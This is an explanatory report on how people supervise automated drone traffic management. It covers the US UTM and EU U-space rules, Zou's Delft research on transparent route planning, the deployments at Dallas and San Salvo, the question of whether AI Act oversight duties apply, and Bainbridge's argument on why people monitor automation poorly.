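# Human oversight of automated drone traffic management and what its supervisors need to see

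## Drone traffic management and the people who watch over it

Uncrewed aircraft traffic management (UTM) is the set of rules and digital services that keep drones apart from each other and from crewed aircraft. Software accepts flight plans, checks them against one another, approves them, tracks the drones and, in the more ambitious designs, sends them new routes while they fly. People supervise the software but seldom steer individual drones.

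NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, drew up the first American concept for unmanned aircraft system traffic management (UTM) between 2014 and 2016, and later revised it with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. In the same years SESAR, a European research partnership for air traffic management, developed the European Union's version, called U-space. Both concepts leave conventional air traffic control in place for crewed aircraft. According to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)*, the new services are separate from air traffic services and complement them.

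### Why radio control does not stretch to drones

In air traffic control, a controller (here always a licensed air traffic controller who handles crewed aircraft) monitors a section of airspace, gives each pilot instructions by radio and listens for the pilot to repeat them. Only one person can talk on a frequency at a time, which limits how many aircraft one controller can handle. The method also requires a pilot who can answer. A delivery drone has nobody on board, may be airborne for only a few minutes, and may be one of many that a single employee on the ground is responsible for.

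The controlled airspace around Rotterdam's airport, known as a control zone, covers a large part of the city. *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Zou, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), describes the procedure for flying a drone there. The operator submits a flight plan through a system called GoDrone and asks the Dutch air traffic control organisation, LVNL, for permission. Tower controllers approve or refuse the flight and then monitor it alongside crewed traffic, so their availability and workload limit how many drones can fly in the zone at once. New Dutch rules removed some of this work on 26 November 2026. Commercial operators over much of Rotterdam's port no longer need clearance or continuous radio contact, according to PortNews' *Drones no longer need air traffic control clearance* (2026). They register their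 flight areas with the port's digital system instead. The zones nearest the airport remain outside that system.

Spain's air navigation service, ENAIRE (2026), recorded 7,570 drone operations that needed prior coordination in all of 2025. Two delivery companies, Wing and Flytrex, say they flew about 8,000 deliveries over two Texas suburbs in January and February 2026 alone (Unmanned Airspace, *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service*, 2026). A tower that clears flights one by one could not handle that much traffic. The FAA also considers the written notices that pilots check before a flight poorly suited to frequent automated flights that run close together.

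UTM therefore replaces talk with data. Computers belonging to drone operators, the regulator and the service providers (the organisations that supply UTM services) exchange messages directly. In Europe, EASA's *What is a U-space airspace?* lists four services that every certified U-space provider must be able to supply. EASA is the EU's aviation safety agency. The four are:

- network identification, which gives live flight data for every drone in the airspace;
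- geo-awareness, which tells operators about current restrictions and closed zones;
- flight authorisation, which approves or refuses a flight plan;
- traffic information, which shows where crewed aircraft are.

EASA explains that a provider may also offer weather information and conformance monitoring, which alerts other users when a drone departs from its authorised flight.

### One medical delivery, from plan to landing

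Suppose a hospital wants blood samples flown to a laboratory on the far side of an airport's control zone. The illustrative sequence below combines the European services with the more automated control that Zou studies. Some of its parts exist only in trials and simulators.

The drone operator first submits a plan with a route, a height and a time. The operator's software has already checked the geo-awareness service, so the route avoids areas closed to drones.

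The provider's software then checks for conflicts with other flights. Each approved flight reserves a block of airspace for a set time, and the new plan must not overlap any of them. Separating flights before takeoff in this way is called strategic deconfliction. Aviation commonly settles competing claims first come, first served, so a later applicant has to fly around the reserved airspace or wait, unless it is a medical flight and the rules give those priority.

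If the plan passes, the provider authorises the flight. Inside a control zone, air traffic control is also involved. At Rotterdam, a tower controller has decided on each flight. In a more automated zone, controllers would hand a volume of airspace over to UTM and let software approve individual flights.

Once airborne, the drone reports its position. The provider shares that position with others, shows the operator where crewed aircraft are, and may check the drone's track against its plan.

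An emergency helicopter takes off when a drone is halfway through its flight, and the helicopter's quickest route runs through the drone's airspace. Zou gives this case, and the opposite one of a medical drone that has to pass near a runway, as reasons why completely isolating drones from crewed aircraft will not always be feasible. Air traffic control can temporarily close part of the airspace to drones (dynamic airspace reconfiguration). The system can also send the drone a new route.

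To find that route, the software treats the helicopter as a moving obstacle, predicts where it will be at each moment, and searches for a path that avoids both the helicopter and everything fixed. Zou compares two families of search algorithm. A graph-based algorithm searches a network of connected points for the best chain from start to destination. A sampling-based algorithm tries random points and grows a tree of feasible paths until a branch reaches the destination. If several drones need new routes, the software usually plans them one after another, which is easier than planning them all together. Every aircraft that already has a route becomes a moving obstacle for the next. None of this requires machine learning, and Zou leaves out planners that use it because they still face serious problems of trust and certification in aviation.

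The drone follows the new route and lands, and its block of airspace becomes free for others. At San Salvo in Italy, however, where U-space services are in operation, there is no way to log whether an authorised flight took place, Alberto Iovino of the service provider D-Flight told an industry audience (Butterworth-Hayes, 2026, *Airspace World 2026*).

A person could take part in all of these steps or none of them, depending largely on how the system divides the work between organisations.

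### One service or many

In a centralised system, a single service tracks all the drones in an area and reroutes them. Zou's research assumes a similar system. Zou interprets the European concept of operations to mean that UTM in controlled airspace resembles air traffic control, with mandatory instructions and an automated system that is ultimately responsible for safety. Zou argues that such a system should keep a human supervisor because completely reliable automation does not exist yet, and a failure near an airport could put a drone in the path of an aircraft carrying people.

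Here the supervisor oversees the routing service, checking that it has found a route for every drone, that the new routes stay clear of the helicopter, and that each drone is flying the route it received. One person can, in principle, see the whole situation on one screen, but a fault in the service can affect every drone at once.

In a federated system, which has no such centre, several providers serve their own customers and exchange flight plans with each other. (The FAA uses "federated" to mean cooperative, not related to the federal government.) A drone company can hire a provider or build the conflict-detection service for its own use, as Wing does, according to a post by NASA's Joseph Rios in Unmanned Airspace's *FAA “authorises UTM-based multi-operator BVLOS flights in Dallas ahead of schedule*. UTM gives information and advice, but operators stay responsible for their flights and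 receive no instructions from air traffic control. Whether or not they use a provider, they must also have their own means of avoiding crewed aircraft. The FAA accepts either visual observers on the ground or an approved system that detects and avoids those aircraft.

Human oversight is therefore divided among companies. A drone company's staff watch their own fleet, and a provider's staff watch the service and its connections. A fault between two companies, such as a plan that one system sent and the other never received, may not show up clearly on anybody's screen. This is an inference from the design, not a recorded failure. In a centralised system, by contrast, it is clear who is responsible for the overall picture.

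European law permits an arrangement in between, in which several certified providers may compete in the same U-space airspace but all draw on common information services, a shared source of data on the airspace's boundaries, requirements and providers. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2026) obliges member states to make these data available. According to EASA's *U-Space*, the supplier of common information cannot also be a U-space service provider. However, slides from the Italian regulator, ENAC, in EUROCONTROL's *European Network of U-space Stakeholders* (2025) list D-Flight in both roles at San Salvo. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label "U-space" alone how many organisations handle the drones in a given place, or whose staff would notice a problem.

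### Who supervises, and how closely

A supervisor here is a person who monitors automated drone traffic and can intervene in it. Four groups of people might do this.

Controllers are the obvious candidates to supervise UTM near an airport, since they already have authority over the airspace and know where the crewed traffic is going. Early studies looked at whether they could do this alongside their regular tasks, and Zou reports that the findings pointed towards a separate role.

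The person in that separate role is a dedicated UTM supervisor, who watches the drones and the automation and does not handle crewed traffic. Zou thinks the supervisor need not be a professional controller, and that someone with experience of drone operations could do the job after adequate training. The job description does not specify an employer, so the supervisor might work for the air traffic control organisation or for a service provider.

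Service-provider staff check that position data are arriving and that the software is responding, and they decide what to tell customers when it is not. In a federated system, they would not normally have authority to command a customer's drone.

Drone operators' staff know their own aircraft's battery, cargo and maintenance record, but they may know little about another company's drone a few hundred metres away. Part 108, the proposed US rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, calls some of these staff "flight coordinators". According to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025), a company must not assign a flight coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage, in emergencies as well as in normal conditions.

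People can supervise the software more or less closely, in broadly three ways. In the first, a person must approve each action before it happens, as when the Rotterdam tower controller clears or refuses each drone flight. In the second, the software acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene, as Zou's UTM supervisor does. In the third, people write the rules, test the software and examine the records afterwards, but nobody checks individual decisions as the software makes them. The exchange between Wing and Flytrex comes close to this, at least for conflicts between the two fleets, because their systems share plans and adjust flight paths with no manual coordination between the companies.

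One flight can involve all three. A controller might approve the medical drone's entry into the control zone, software might then separate it from other drones with nobody watching, and a supervisor might monitor the detour around the helicopter. Calling a UTM system "under human oversight" is therefore not very informative unless we also name the function, the person overseeing it and what that person can do. Aviation and AI law also impose duties.

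### Situation awareness and transparency

A supervisor who can intervene still has to know when to do so. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. The helicopter case requires all three. A supervisor could see both aircraft on the screen but not realize that the helicopter has priority, or know that it has priority but misjudge how soon the two will meet.

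Automation makes this harder because some of what matters happens inside the software. Transparency here means letting people see into the automation. Designers sometimes use the word for nearly the opposite, an interface so smooth that the user forgets it is there, but Zou sets that meaning aside. An earlier simulator experiment on UTM illustrates the need for transparency. Some operators asked why the automation had sent a drone along a different path from the one they expected, because the screen showed them the decision without the reason for it.

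Three kinds of information help answer such questions. Operational transparency covers what the automation is doing, what it intends and what will result, for example that the drone is turning left to let the helicopter pass and will arrive two minutes late. Domain transparency covers the limits on any solution, such as the battery's range, the wind and the closed airspace, and lets a supervisor see that the shorter path was never available. Engineering transparency covers how the algorithm works inside, including the routes it explored and how it scored each one. Testing is needed to find out which of these a supervisor can use with a helicopter approaching and perhaps a minute to decide, and the results may differ from what people ask for when they have time to think.

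### What is in use in December 2026

UTM is in commercial use, but on a small scale and in its simpler forms. The best-documented American case is in Dallas, where in July 2024 the FAA (2024) authorised the delivery companies Wing and Zipline to fly in the same airspace, with UTM services keeping their drones apart. This was the first approval of its kind in the United States. The agency has since begun issuing letters of acceptance that let providers supply strategic deconfliction to commercial operators. By January 2026, 17 providers and operators were participating in its evaluation programme.

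Wing and Flytrex were in the air at the same time on 30 of 31 active days in January and February 2026, and they report no airspace conflicts. These results are good, but they are the companies' own figures, cover two months, and concern only conflicts between drones. Each operator had to avoid crewed aircraft by other means, and the FAA's plans for the Dallas site, in its *Listening Session Industry*, confined the flights to uncontrolled airspace below 400 feet (about 120 metres). The FAA's *UFT Final Report* (2023), on an earlier round of government tests, found that the industry standard for exchanging plans should support deconfliction among several providers, but listed gaps in how developers had implemented it, including one in conformance monitoring.

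Wider use in the United States depends on pending regulation. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final Part 108 rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, days before its deadline. A companion proposal, Part 146, would bring automated data service providers under FAA oversight, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

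Europe has more drone traffic law but fewer flights. San Salvo opened on 1 January 2026, and in May it was still the only fully certified U-space airspace operating in the EU. It covers about 307 square kilometres of sparsely populated land, up to 120 metres high. Its planners designed it around Amazon's delivery drones, but Amazon withdrew a few days before the launch. Eleven other drone companies have since joined, with lighter point-to-point flights. ENAC had announced the airspace for experimental activities and emergency operations, according to Avion Tourism's *ENAC launches the first European U-Space* (2025).

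There is some dispute over whether this counts as U-space in operation. The consultancy Egis wrote in the spring, in *U-space implementation in Europe* (2026), that no member state had a fully operational U-space with all the mandated services, although it too counted San Salvo as operational. In November ten EU governments went further and told the Union's transport ministers that no U-space had materialised, as Kesteloo reported in *Ten EU States Say Drone Strategy Is 20% Done*. Taken literally, that claim is hard to reconcile with San Salvo, but it is easier to accept as a judgement on the network of busy drone airspaces that the policy promised. Providers are being certified faster than U-space areas are opening for them to work in. EASA certified its first, ANRA, in May 2025 (AIN, *EASA Certifies First U-space Service Provider*, 2025). On 25 November 2026 ENAC announced the fourth in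 Europe, STRADAai, but no new U-space areas (LSDI, *Droni, ENAC certifica STRADAai per i servizi U-Space*, 2026).

The more demanding parts of the medical flight are further from being in service. The EU's one working U-space, at San Salvo, does not use dynamic airspace reconfiguration, because reconfiguration applies only in controlled airspace and San Salvo lies in uncontrolled airspace. Unmanned Airspace reported that Italian organisations have included the measure in demonstrations and simulations, and a project in the Antwerp control zone plans for it. None of the services in Dallas, San Salvo or the port of Rotterdam has a central system that steers drones around crewed aircraft near an airport. People have supervised that kind of system in simulators. Zou's simulator work studies conflicts between drones and crewed aircraft and assumes that onboard equipment will keep the drones away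 from each other, which is nearly the reverse of what Dallas covers.

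## What aviation and AI rules require of human supervisors

European and American aviation rules assign most duties in drone traffic management to organisations. They set out which data a service provider has to send, how quickly, and what a drone company has to do when the data stop. They rarely require a particular person to be watching. Europe's rules are in force. The main American rule was still a proposal in early December 2026, but it is more explicit about who supervises. The EU's AI Act has an article on human oversight, but it probably does not apply directly to UTM software.

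### Three European regulations

The EU adopted its three U-space regulations together in April 2021, and they have applied since 26 January 2023. EASA's *What are the applicable U-space regulations?* divides the subject matter as follows:

- Regulation 2021/664 covers the designation of U-space airspace, the certification of service providers and the duties of drone operators.
- Regulation 2021/665 covers air traffic services, including the temporary closing of airspace to drones.
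- Regulation 2021/666 covers crewed aircraft, which have to make themselves electronically visible in U-space airspace.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) requires four basic services in every U-space airspace, including network identification and traffic information. Each member state decides whether to also require weather information and conformance monitoring, after assessing the risks of the airspace. Where a state does not require conformance monitoring, a supervisor may still see a drone's position on a map, but the regulation does not require any service to raise an alert when the drone leaves its authorised route.

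EASA publishes two kinds of text alongside these regulations. An "acceptable means of compliance" describes one way of meeting a legal duty, and a company may use another if it can satisfy the authority. "Guidance material" explains the rules and makes recommendations. Neither is binding, but together they come much closer than the regulations to describing what information a human supervisor should receive.

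The visibility duty in Regulation 2021/666 applies to crewed aircraft that are not under air traffic control. According to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2022), service providers may install private antennas to detect these aircraft, but they share the resulting information only under a specific agreement. Without one, two providers in the same airspace could show their customers different sets of crewed aircraft.

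### Where people appear in the U-space rules

Regulation 2021/664 does not require a human supervisor of drone traffic. It uses the word "oversight" for the work of the national authorities that certify and audit service providers. Those authorities must employ staff with enough knowledge, experience and training for their tasks. Service providers have a less direct staffing duty. To be certified, they must run the management system that Regulation 2017/373 prescribes for air traffic organisations. That system includes making sure that staff are trained and competent, but it does not describe a post for monitoring drones.

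European drone law does name the remote pilot. Under the general drone regulation, 2019/947, a company flying in the medium-risk "specific" category must designate a remote pilot for each flight or, if the operation is autonomous, set out in its procedures who performs the remote pilot's tasks. In principle, a company can therefore comply with staff who never steer a drone, provided its procedures make clear who is responsible for what.

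Most of the authorisation process can run without people. A drone operator's request must include the planned path with its times, the drone's endurance and the procedure for a lost control link. If the provider finds no conflict with another flight, it accepts the request and states how far the drone may deviate from that path. When the operator is ready to fly, it asks the provider to activate the authorisation. The provider must then keep checking the flight against new airspace restrictions and crewed traffic, and may change or withdraw the authorisation at any point. No step requires human approval, and the regulation defines a U-space service as one that relies on digital services and automation.

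The provider must tell the operator whether it has accepted or refused a request and may propose an alternative, but the regulation does not require it to give a reason. Operators in the earlier simulator experiment asked why a drone had taken an unexpected path, and they could have the same question about a system that complies with the regulation.

The European Commission regulation also assigns responsibility for avoiding collisions differently from the centralised system that Zou studied. Once a drone operator receives traffic information, it must take the relevant action to avoid any collision hazard. The provider can amend an authorisation, but the regulation does not set up a central service that steers every drone around a helicopter. The mandatory instructions that Zou finds in the European concept of operations go further than the law now in force.

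### Information that has to reach the drone operator

Under EASA's acceptable means of compliance, drone operators should monitor the U-space services throughout a flight. They should watch for changes to the airspace or the authorisation, traffic that could cause a collision and, where the service exists, alerts that the drone has left its plan. EASA treats losing the link to the service provider as a safety problem in itself, because the operator stops receiving information that might require a reaction. How closely operators have to monitor may vary, for example between "hands-on" and "hands-off" operations.

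Providers, for their part, should work out which information needs immediate attention and make sure that it attracts attention. EASA's examples are:

- a degraded service;
- a change in the airspace or in the flight authorisation;
- a nearby emergency;
- a drone that departs from its plan or breaches its authorisation;
- crewed traffic that may come into conflict with the drone;
- unauthorised traffic close by.

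The guidance recommends more than one form of alert for such information, for example a flashing symbol together with a sound or a telephone message. It notes that a busy operator may not be able to keep looking for new information, and warns against distracting alerts.

EASA's guidance gives 20 nautical miles (about 37 kilometres) horizontally and 5,000 feet vertically as a possible reference for monitoring crewed traffic. The horizontal figure is how far an aircraft flying at 120 knots (about 220 kilometres an hour) travels in ten minutes, the time the operator is assumed to need to react. Two delivery drones may be only a few hundred metres apart, and that gap will look very small on a display that covers the whole area.

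Drone companies may build their own interfaces on top of a provider's data feed. EASA expects such an interface to carry the U-space information all the way to the person in charge of operating the drone, without degrading its performance. A company that received every alert on a server but never displayed it would fall short of this expectation. EASA's guidance on the general duties of providers contains no comparable statement about a person at the service provider.

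If the provider's services fail or degrade, operators should safely end their active flights as soon as possible, unless they have shown to their authority that continuing is not hazardous to others. As good practice, the provider should announce the degradation within 30 seconds. Under the rules, the operator's contingency plan determines whether a person or an automatic procedure then lands the drones.

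### How controllers close airspace to drones

Air traffic control has the clearest human authority over U-space. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/665* (2021) requires air traffic control units to temporarily limit the area open to drones when short-term changes in crewed traffic demand it, and to notify U-space service providers in time. Air traffic service providers must also supply the data on crewed aircraft that U-space needs. They remain responsible for serving crewed aircraft, but the regulation does not make controllers responsible for separating drones from each other.

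Take the emergency helicopter whose route crosses a U-space airspace near an airport. EASA's guidance describes this sequence:

1. The control unit sends drone operators a preliminary alert through their service providers.
2. It publishes the restriction through the common information services.
3. The providers check every authorised flight against the restriction and cancel or amend authorisations.
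4. The drone operators leave the closed area or land.
5. The providers confirm to the control unit that the area is clear.
6. The controller clears the helicopter to enter, and lifts the restriction once it has passed through.

The controller reconfigures the airspace and never instructs a drone directly. A command therefore passes through two other organisations before any drone turns, and the provider sends back the confirmation. Air traffic service providers may receive each drone's position, height, course, speed and emergency status through network identification, so a controller could check the confirmation independently. None of the guidance on airspace reconfiguration requires the controller to have a display of this data or to make that check.

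EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-ATS* (2022) advises controllers to use this power only when a drone and a crewed aircraft risk colliding, since a closure may force drones to land. It also suggests closing the airspace in phases. A control unit can lower the ceiling so that the helicopter passes above the drones, close one section down to the ground, or close the whole airspace. Special operations get priority, and these can include drone flights as well as crewed ones. A controller who sees only "helicopter" and "drone" may not know that the helicopter and the medical drone both have a claim to priority. Control units are expected to get this information from the service providers.

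EASA borrows its alert timing from an industry standard on geofencing. A drone operator should receive a caution early enough for the drone to reach the exit at its expected ground speed before the restriction starts, with a suggested minimum of two minutes. An earlier advisory alert should come either ten minutes ahead or five times as far ahead as the caution. The two options are the same for a two-minute caution, but a drone three kilometres from the exit and flying at 15 metres per second would need a caution 200 seconds ahead, and five times that is almost 17 minutes.

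EASA's two documents describe the two minutes slightly differently. The guidance on air traffic services describes them as a minimum warning before the restriction, whereas one passage in the U-space guidance adds two minutes after the restriction becomes active. Anyone designing a countdown for a supervisor's screen would have to agree with the local authority on when the countdown should end.

An emergency helicopter may not give ten minutes' notice. Under the guidance, air traffic service providers should arrange for operators of crewed special operations to give warning as early as possible. Drones already in flight should be able to finish their flights, except in emergencies. The guidance does not specify what a controller should do if a drone fails to leave and the helicopter cannot wait.

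### EASA's levels of AI

EASA also addresses human authority more generally in a concept paper on machine learning in aviation, which offers guidance to companies developing such systems but has no legal force. EASA classifies a system by what it does and how much authority the human user retains. The UTM examples in the table are illustrations that do not come from EASA.

| Level | What the system does | The user's authority | What it might mean in UTM |
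|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Software predicts where a helicopter will be |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Software proposes detours and a person chooses one |
| 2A | Carries out decisions that the user directs | Full | A person selects a detour and software sends it to the drone |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the user supervises | Partial | Software reroutes drones and a supervisor can override it |
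| 3A | Decides and acts, with the user stepping in when alerted | Limited | Software reroutes drones and calls somebody if it finds no route |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | Software separates two fleets with nobody watching |

The paper gives detailed guidance for Levels 1 and 2 only. Zou's UTM supervisor, who watches continuously and can intervene, would fit Level 2B if the software used machine learning. If the same supervisor checked the traffic only after an alarm, the system would be closer to Level 3A, which the detailed guidance doesn't cover. The level depends on what the supervisor does in practice, so a company could buy a Level 2B system and end up running it as 3A if supervisors wait for alarms on quiet night shifts.

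EASA divides explainability by audience. Engineers, authorities and accident investigators need to understand how a system was developed and why it behaved as it did. The person using it during operations needs an explanation that is relevant to the situation, suitably detailed and available in time to be useful. The first kind of explanation resembles what this field calls engineering transparency, and the second is closer to operational and domain transparency. A record of every route the algorithm explored might satisfy an investigator but not help a supervisor who has a minute to decide.

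EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming". In cooperation (2A), the system helps users with their own task under a fixed division of labour. In collaboration (2B), the user and the system work towards a shared goal and may reassign tasks as they go, so the system has to support a shared awareness of the situation. This is a demanding standard for a traffic display, because sending a correct route would not be enough if the supervisor was wrong about which helicopter the software was avoiding.

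This guidance all concerns machine learning, which the route planners in Zou's work do not use. Two UTM systems could therefore produce the same detour for the same drone but fall under different guidance, because one learned from data and the other searched a network of points. The difference is hard to justify from the supervisor's point of view, since an unexplained detour is equally puzzling in both cases.

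EASA began to turn its guidance into formal specifications with a consultation document, NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA presents the document as detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In slides about the proposal from the same month, EASA moved over-reliance on AI from the ethics objectives to human factors, alongside screen design and training.

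The consultation on NPA 2025-07 was to last three months, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to add the general specifications to the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA lists both the U-space regulation and the air traffic management regulation as related rules, so the second proposal could lead to specific duties for UTM. NPA 2025-07 itself creates no duties, because a notice of proposed amendment is not binding.

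### Does Article 14 of the AI Act reach UTM software?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. These requirements would make a reasonable specification for a UTM supervisor's workstation, but the article applies to UTM software only if several conditions are met.

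The software must first be an AI system under the Act, meaning that it infers from its inputs how to generate its outputs. A planner trained on past traffic would qualify, but the conventional planners that Zou compares might not. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 on the definition exclude programs based on classical heuristics. Their example is a chess program, which searches through possible moves much as a conventional planner searches through possible routes.

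For the AI Act's human oversight requirements to apply, the software must be high-risk as well as an AI system. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including safety components in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but air traffic is not on the list. The Act's recitals tie "critical digital infrastructure" to an existing EU list of things like data centres, cloud services and internet exchange points, and that list puts air traffic control under transport. This weakens the argument that UTM is critical digital infrastructure because it is a set of data services.

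The other way for an AI system to be high-risk is through product law. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an independent conformity assessment. Section B of that annex includes the EU's basic aviation regulation, 2018/1139, but only for the design, production and marketing of unmanned aircraft and their engines, propellers, parts and remote-control equipment. Flight authorisation software on a provider's server does not appear to be any of these. A central service that sends a drone new routes to follow automatically is harder to classify, because one could describe it as remote-control equipment.

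That uncertainty matters little for Article 14. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems connected with Section B products, and Article 14 is not one of them. So Article 14 does not apply directly to UTM software that falls within Section B, and software that falls outside it is not high-risk by that route. The most defensible reading is that Article 14 does not bind UTM developers directly.

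It can still influence them through aviation law. Article 108 of the AI Act amends Regulation 2018/1139 so that the Commission must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, of the Act, including Article 14, when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. The amended provisions include those on unmanned aircraft and Article 43, on air traffic management, which the Commission cites as the legal basis for the regulation on airspace reconfiguration. NPA 2025-07 relies on this link.

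"Take into account" is weaker than "comply with", and Article 108 does not mention Section 3 of the Act. That section includes Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Aviation law could therefore take from the Act a requirement that software be supervisable, but not one that suitable people supervise it. EASA and the Commission remain free to add the second requirement.

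The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported. EASA's own timetable matters more for UTM. Article 108 already applies, but it has practical effect only as the Commission adopts new aviation rules.

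### Supervisory jobs in the American proposal

In the United States, the existing rule for small drones, Part 107, requires a waiver for one person to act as remote pilot for more than one drone at a time. Delivery companies work under a mix of air carrier certificates, waivers and exemptions. Part 108, which the FAA proposed on 7 August 2025, would replace much of this for flights beyond the pilot's sight. It would make the company responsible for safe operation and would not require the people overseeing the flights to hold pilot certificates.

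The proposal defines two jobs. An operations supervisor has overall responsibility for the safety and security of the company's drone operations, including the staff involved. A flight coordinator oversees flights as they happen and steps in when necessary. The flight coordinator is closer to what this report calls a "supervisor", because the operations supervisor is more like a manager than a person at a traffic display.

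A flight coordinator would have little opportunity to fly by hand. The proposal assumes highly automated drones with what the FAA calls simplified user interaction, in which the person gives a general command, such as to return or land, and the automation works out the control movements. This rules out some mistakes, but a coordinator who sees a drone heading for an obstacle can intervene only with the available commands. The choice of commands is therefore a safety decision, which the manufacturer has largely made beforehand.

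Companies would have to develop training programmes for these employees, keep detailed records, and ensure that staff are qualified and fit for duty, according to DLA Piper's summary, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025; BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight"). The US Transportation Security Administration would vet both operations supervisors and flight coordinators, including their criminal and immigration histories, as Crowell & Moring's *Landmark proposed rule may open American skies to expanded commercial drone deployments* explains. For the number of drones per coordinator, the proposal sets the general test of safe management that Autonomy Global described, leaving the company to show that any particular number is safe.

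Under the accompanying proposal, Part 146, an automated data service provider would need an FAA certificate and a separate authorisation for each service, such as strategic deconfliction or conformance monitoring, with requirements scaled to the risk. NBAA (2025), the American business aviation association, notes that drone companies could still supply their own services through the same approval process. The same company would then employ both the flight coordinators and the people looking after the traffic service, which would make it easier for them to talk to each other, though faults between companies would remain hard to see.

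The two jurisdictions also seem to differ on subcontractors. A certified provider in Europe may subcontract its services to entities that remain under its management control. According to Autonomy Global, the American proposal would let certificated providers rely on vendors outside their direct control, as long as the providers still met the overall requirements. A provider's staff might then have to explain a failure in a vendor's software to customers without being able to inspect it.

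Part 108 would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances, Ryan reports. The coordinator might not know that such an aircraft was there, and safety would depend on its pilot spotting a small drone. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, those in the busier classes of controlled airspace, and those over the most densely populated areas. Europe's Regulation 2021/666 instead puts the burden on crewed aircraft to make themselves electronically visible. The FAA reopened public comment on electronic visibility and right of way in January 2026, so these provisions are among the more likely to change.

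It is not yet public whether the final rule changes the two jobs, the limits on manual control or the duties of data service providers. An executive order set a deadline, which DLA Piper calculated as 2 April 2026, and the FAA missed it. The agency sent the final Part 108 rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July. According to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026), the rule's contents were not public at that point. The review had not ended by early December. These provisions are therefore still proposals, and a company that designs a control room around them now risks finding that the final wording is different.

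### Who must see, who must intervene, and what the rules leave open

The European entries below combine binding regulations with EASA's non-binding guidance. The American entries describe the proposals of August 2025.

| Person | Must be able to see | Must be able to do | Not specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller (EU) | Confirmation that drones have left closed airspace; conformance alerts where the state requires that service | Close U-space airspace wholly or partly; keep crewed aircraft out until it is clear | Whether to display individual drones; what to do if one does not leave in an emergency |
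| Service provider's staff (EU) | No named person; the organisation must check flights against restrictions and monitor its incoming data | No named person; the organisation must amend or withdraw authorisations and announce degraded service | Whether anyone has to watch; whether that person can override the software |
| Drone operator's staff (EU) | Airspace and authorisation changes, nearby traffic, loss of service | Avoid collisions, leave closed airspace or land, declare an emergency | The number of drones per person; the reason for a refusal or a new route |
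| Flight coordinator (US, proposed) | Enough to oversee the assigned flights safely | Intervene through the commands that the automated drone accepts | A fixed number of drones; the final legal text |
| Operations supervisor (US, proposed) | Enough to manage the safety and security of the whole operation | Direct the company's staff and operations | How closely to follow live traffic |
| Dedicated UTM supervisor, as Zou proposes | No rule | No rule | The entire job, including employer, training and authority over other companies' drones |

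## Why people are poor monitors of reliable automation

Neither the European nor the American rules describe the job of a person who watches a rerouting service all day. Research on other automated systems, mostly industrial plants, cockpits and laboratory versions of them, suggests that this job is harder than it looks. People who only monitor tend to notice problems late and may be out of practice when they have to act. Researchers disagree about how much this applies to professionals doing realistic work.

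### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist mainly concerned with industrial process control, gave the classic account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers who see human operators as unreliable and inefficient automate as much of the work as they can, but they can only automate what they know how to specify. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, including handling abnormal situations that nobody planned for.

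Those situations require skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing around its target. An expert who has spent a long time just monitoring may perform like a beginner. The expert also has to take over after something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

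Operators also need knowledge of the process, which they retain by using it and seeing the results; classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. UTM has no former manual operators. The FAA's *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a person used to do, but nobody has ever routed hundreds of delivery drones by hand. A controller who becomes a UTM supervisor brings experience of crewed aircraft, and other recruits may have no comparable experience.

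The operator must also know what is happening now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they formed predictions and tentative decisions, which are more useful than a list of readings. A supervisor who looks up because an alarm has sounded has none of these, and may have only two minutes to form them before an airspace closes, the minimum warning EASA suggests.

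Bainbridge also thought a supervisor could not check the software's work in detail, even without having to take over. If a computer does the job because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. The person can only judge whether they look acceptable. A UTM supervisor who sees twelve drones turn at once can confirm that none is pointing at the helicopter, but cannot recalculate their routes to find out whether two of them will conflict three minutes later.

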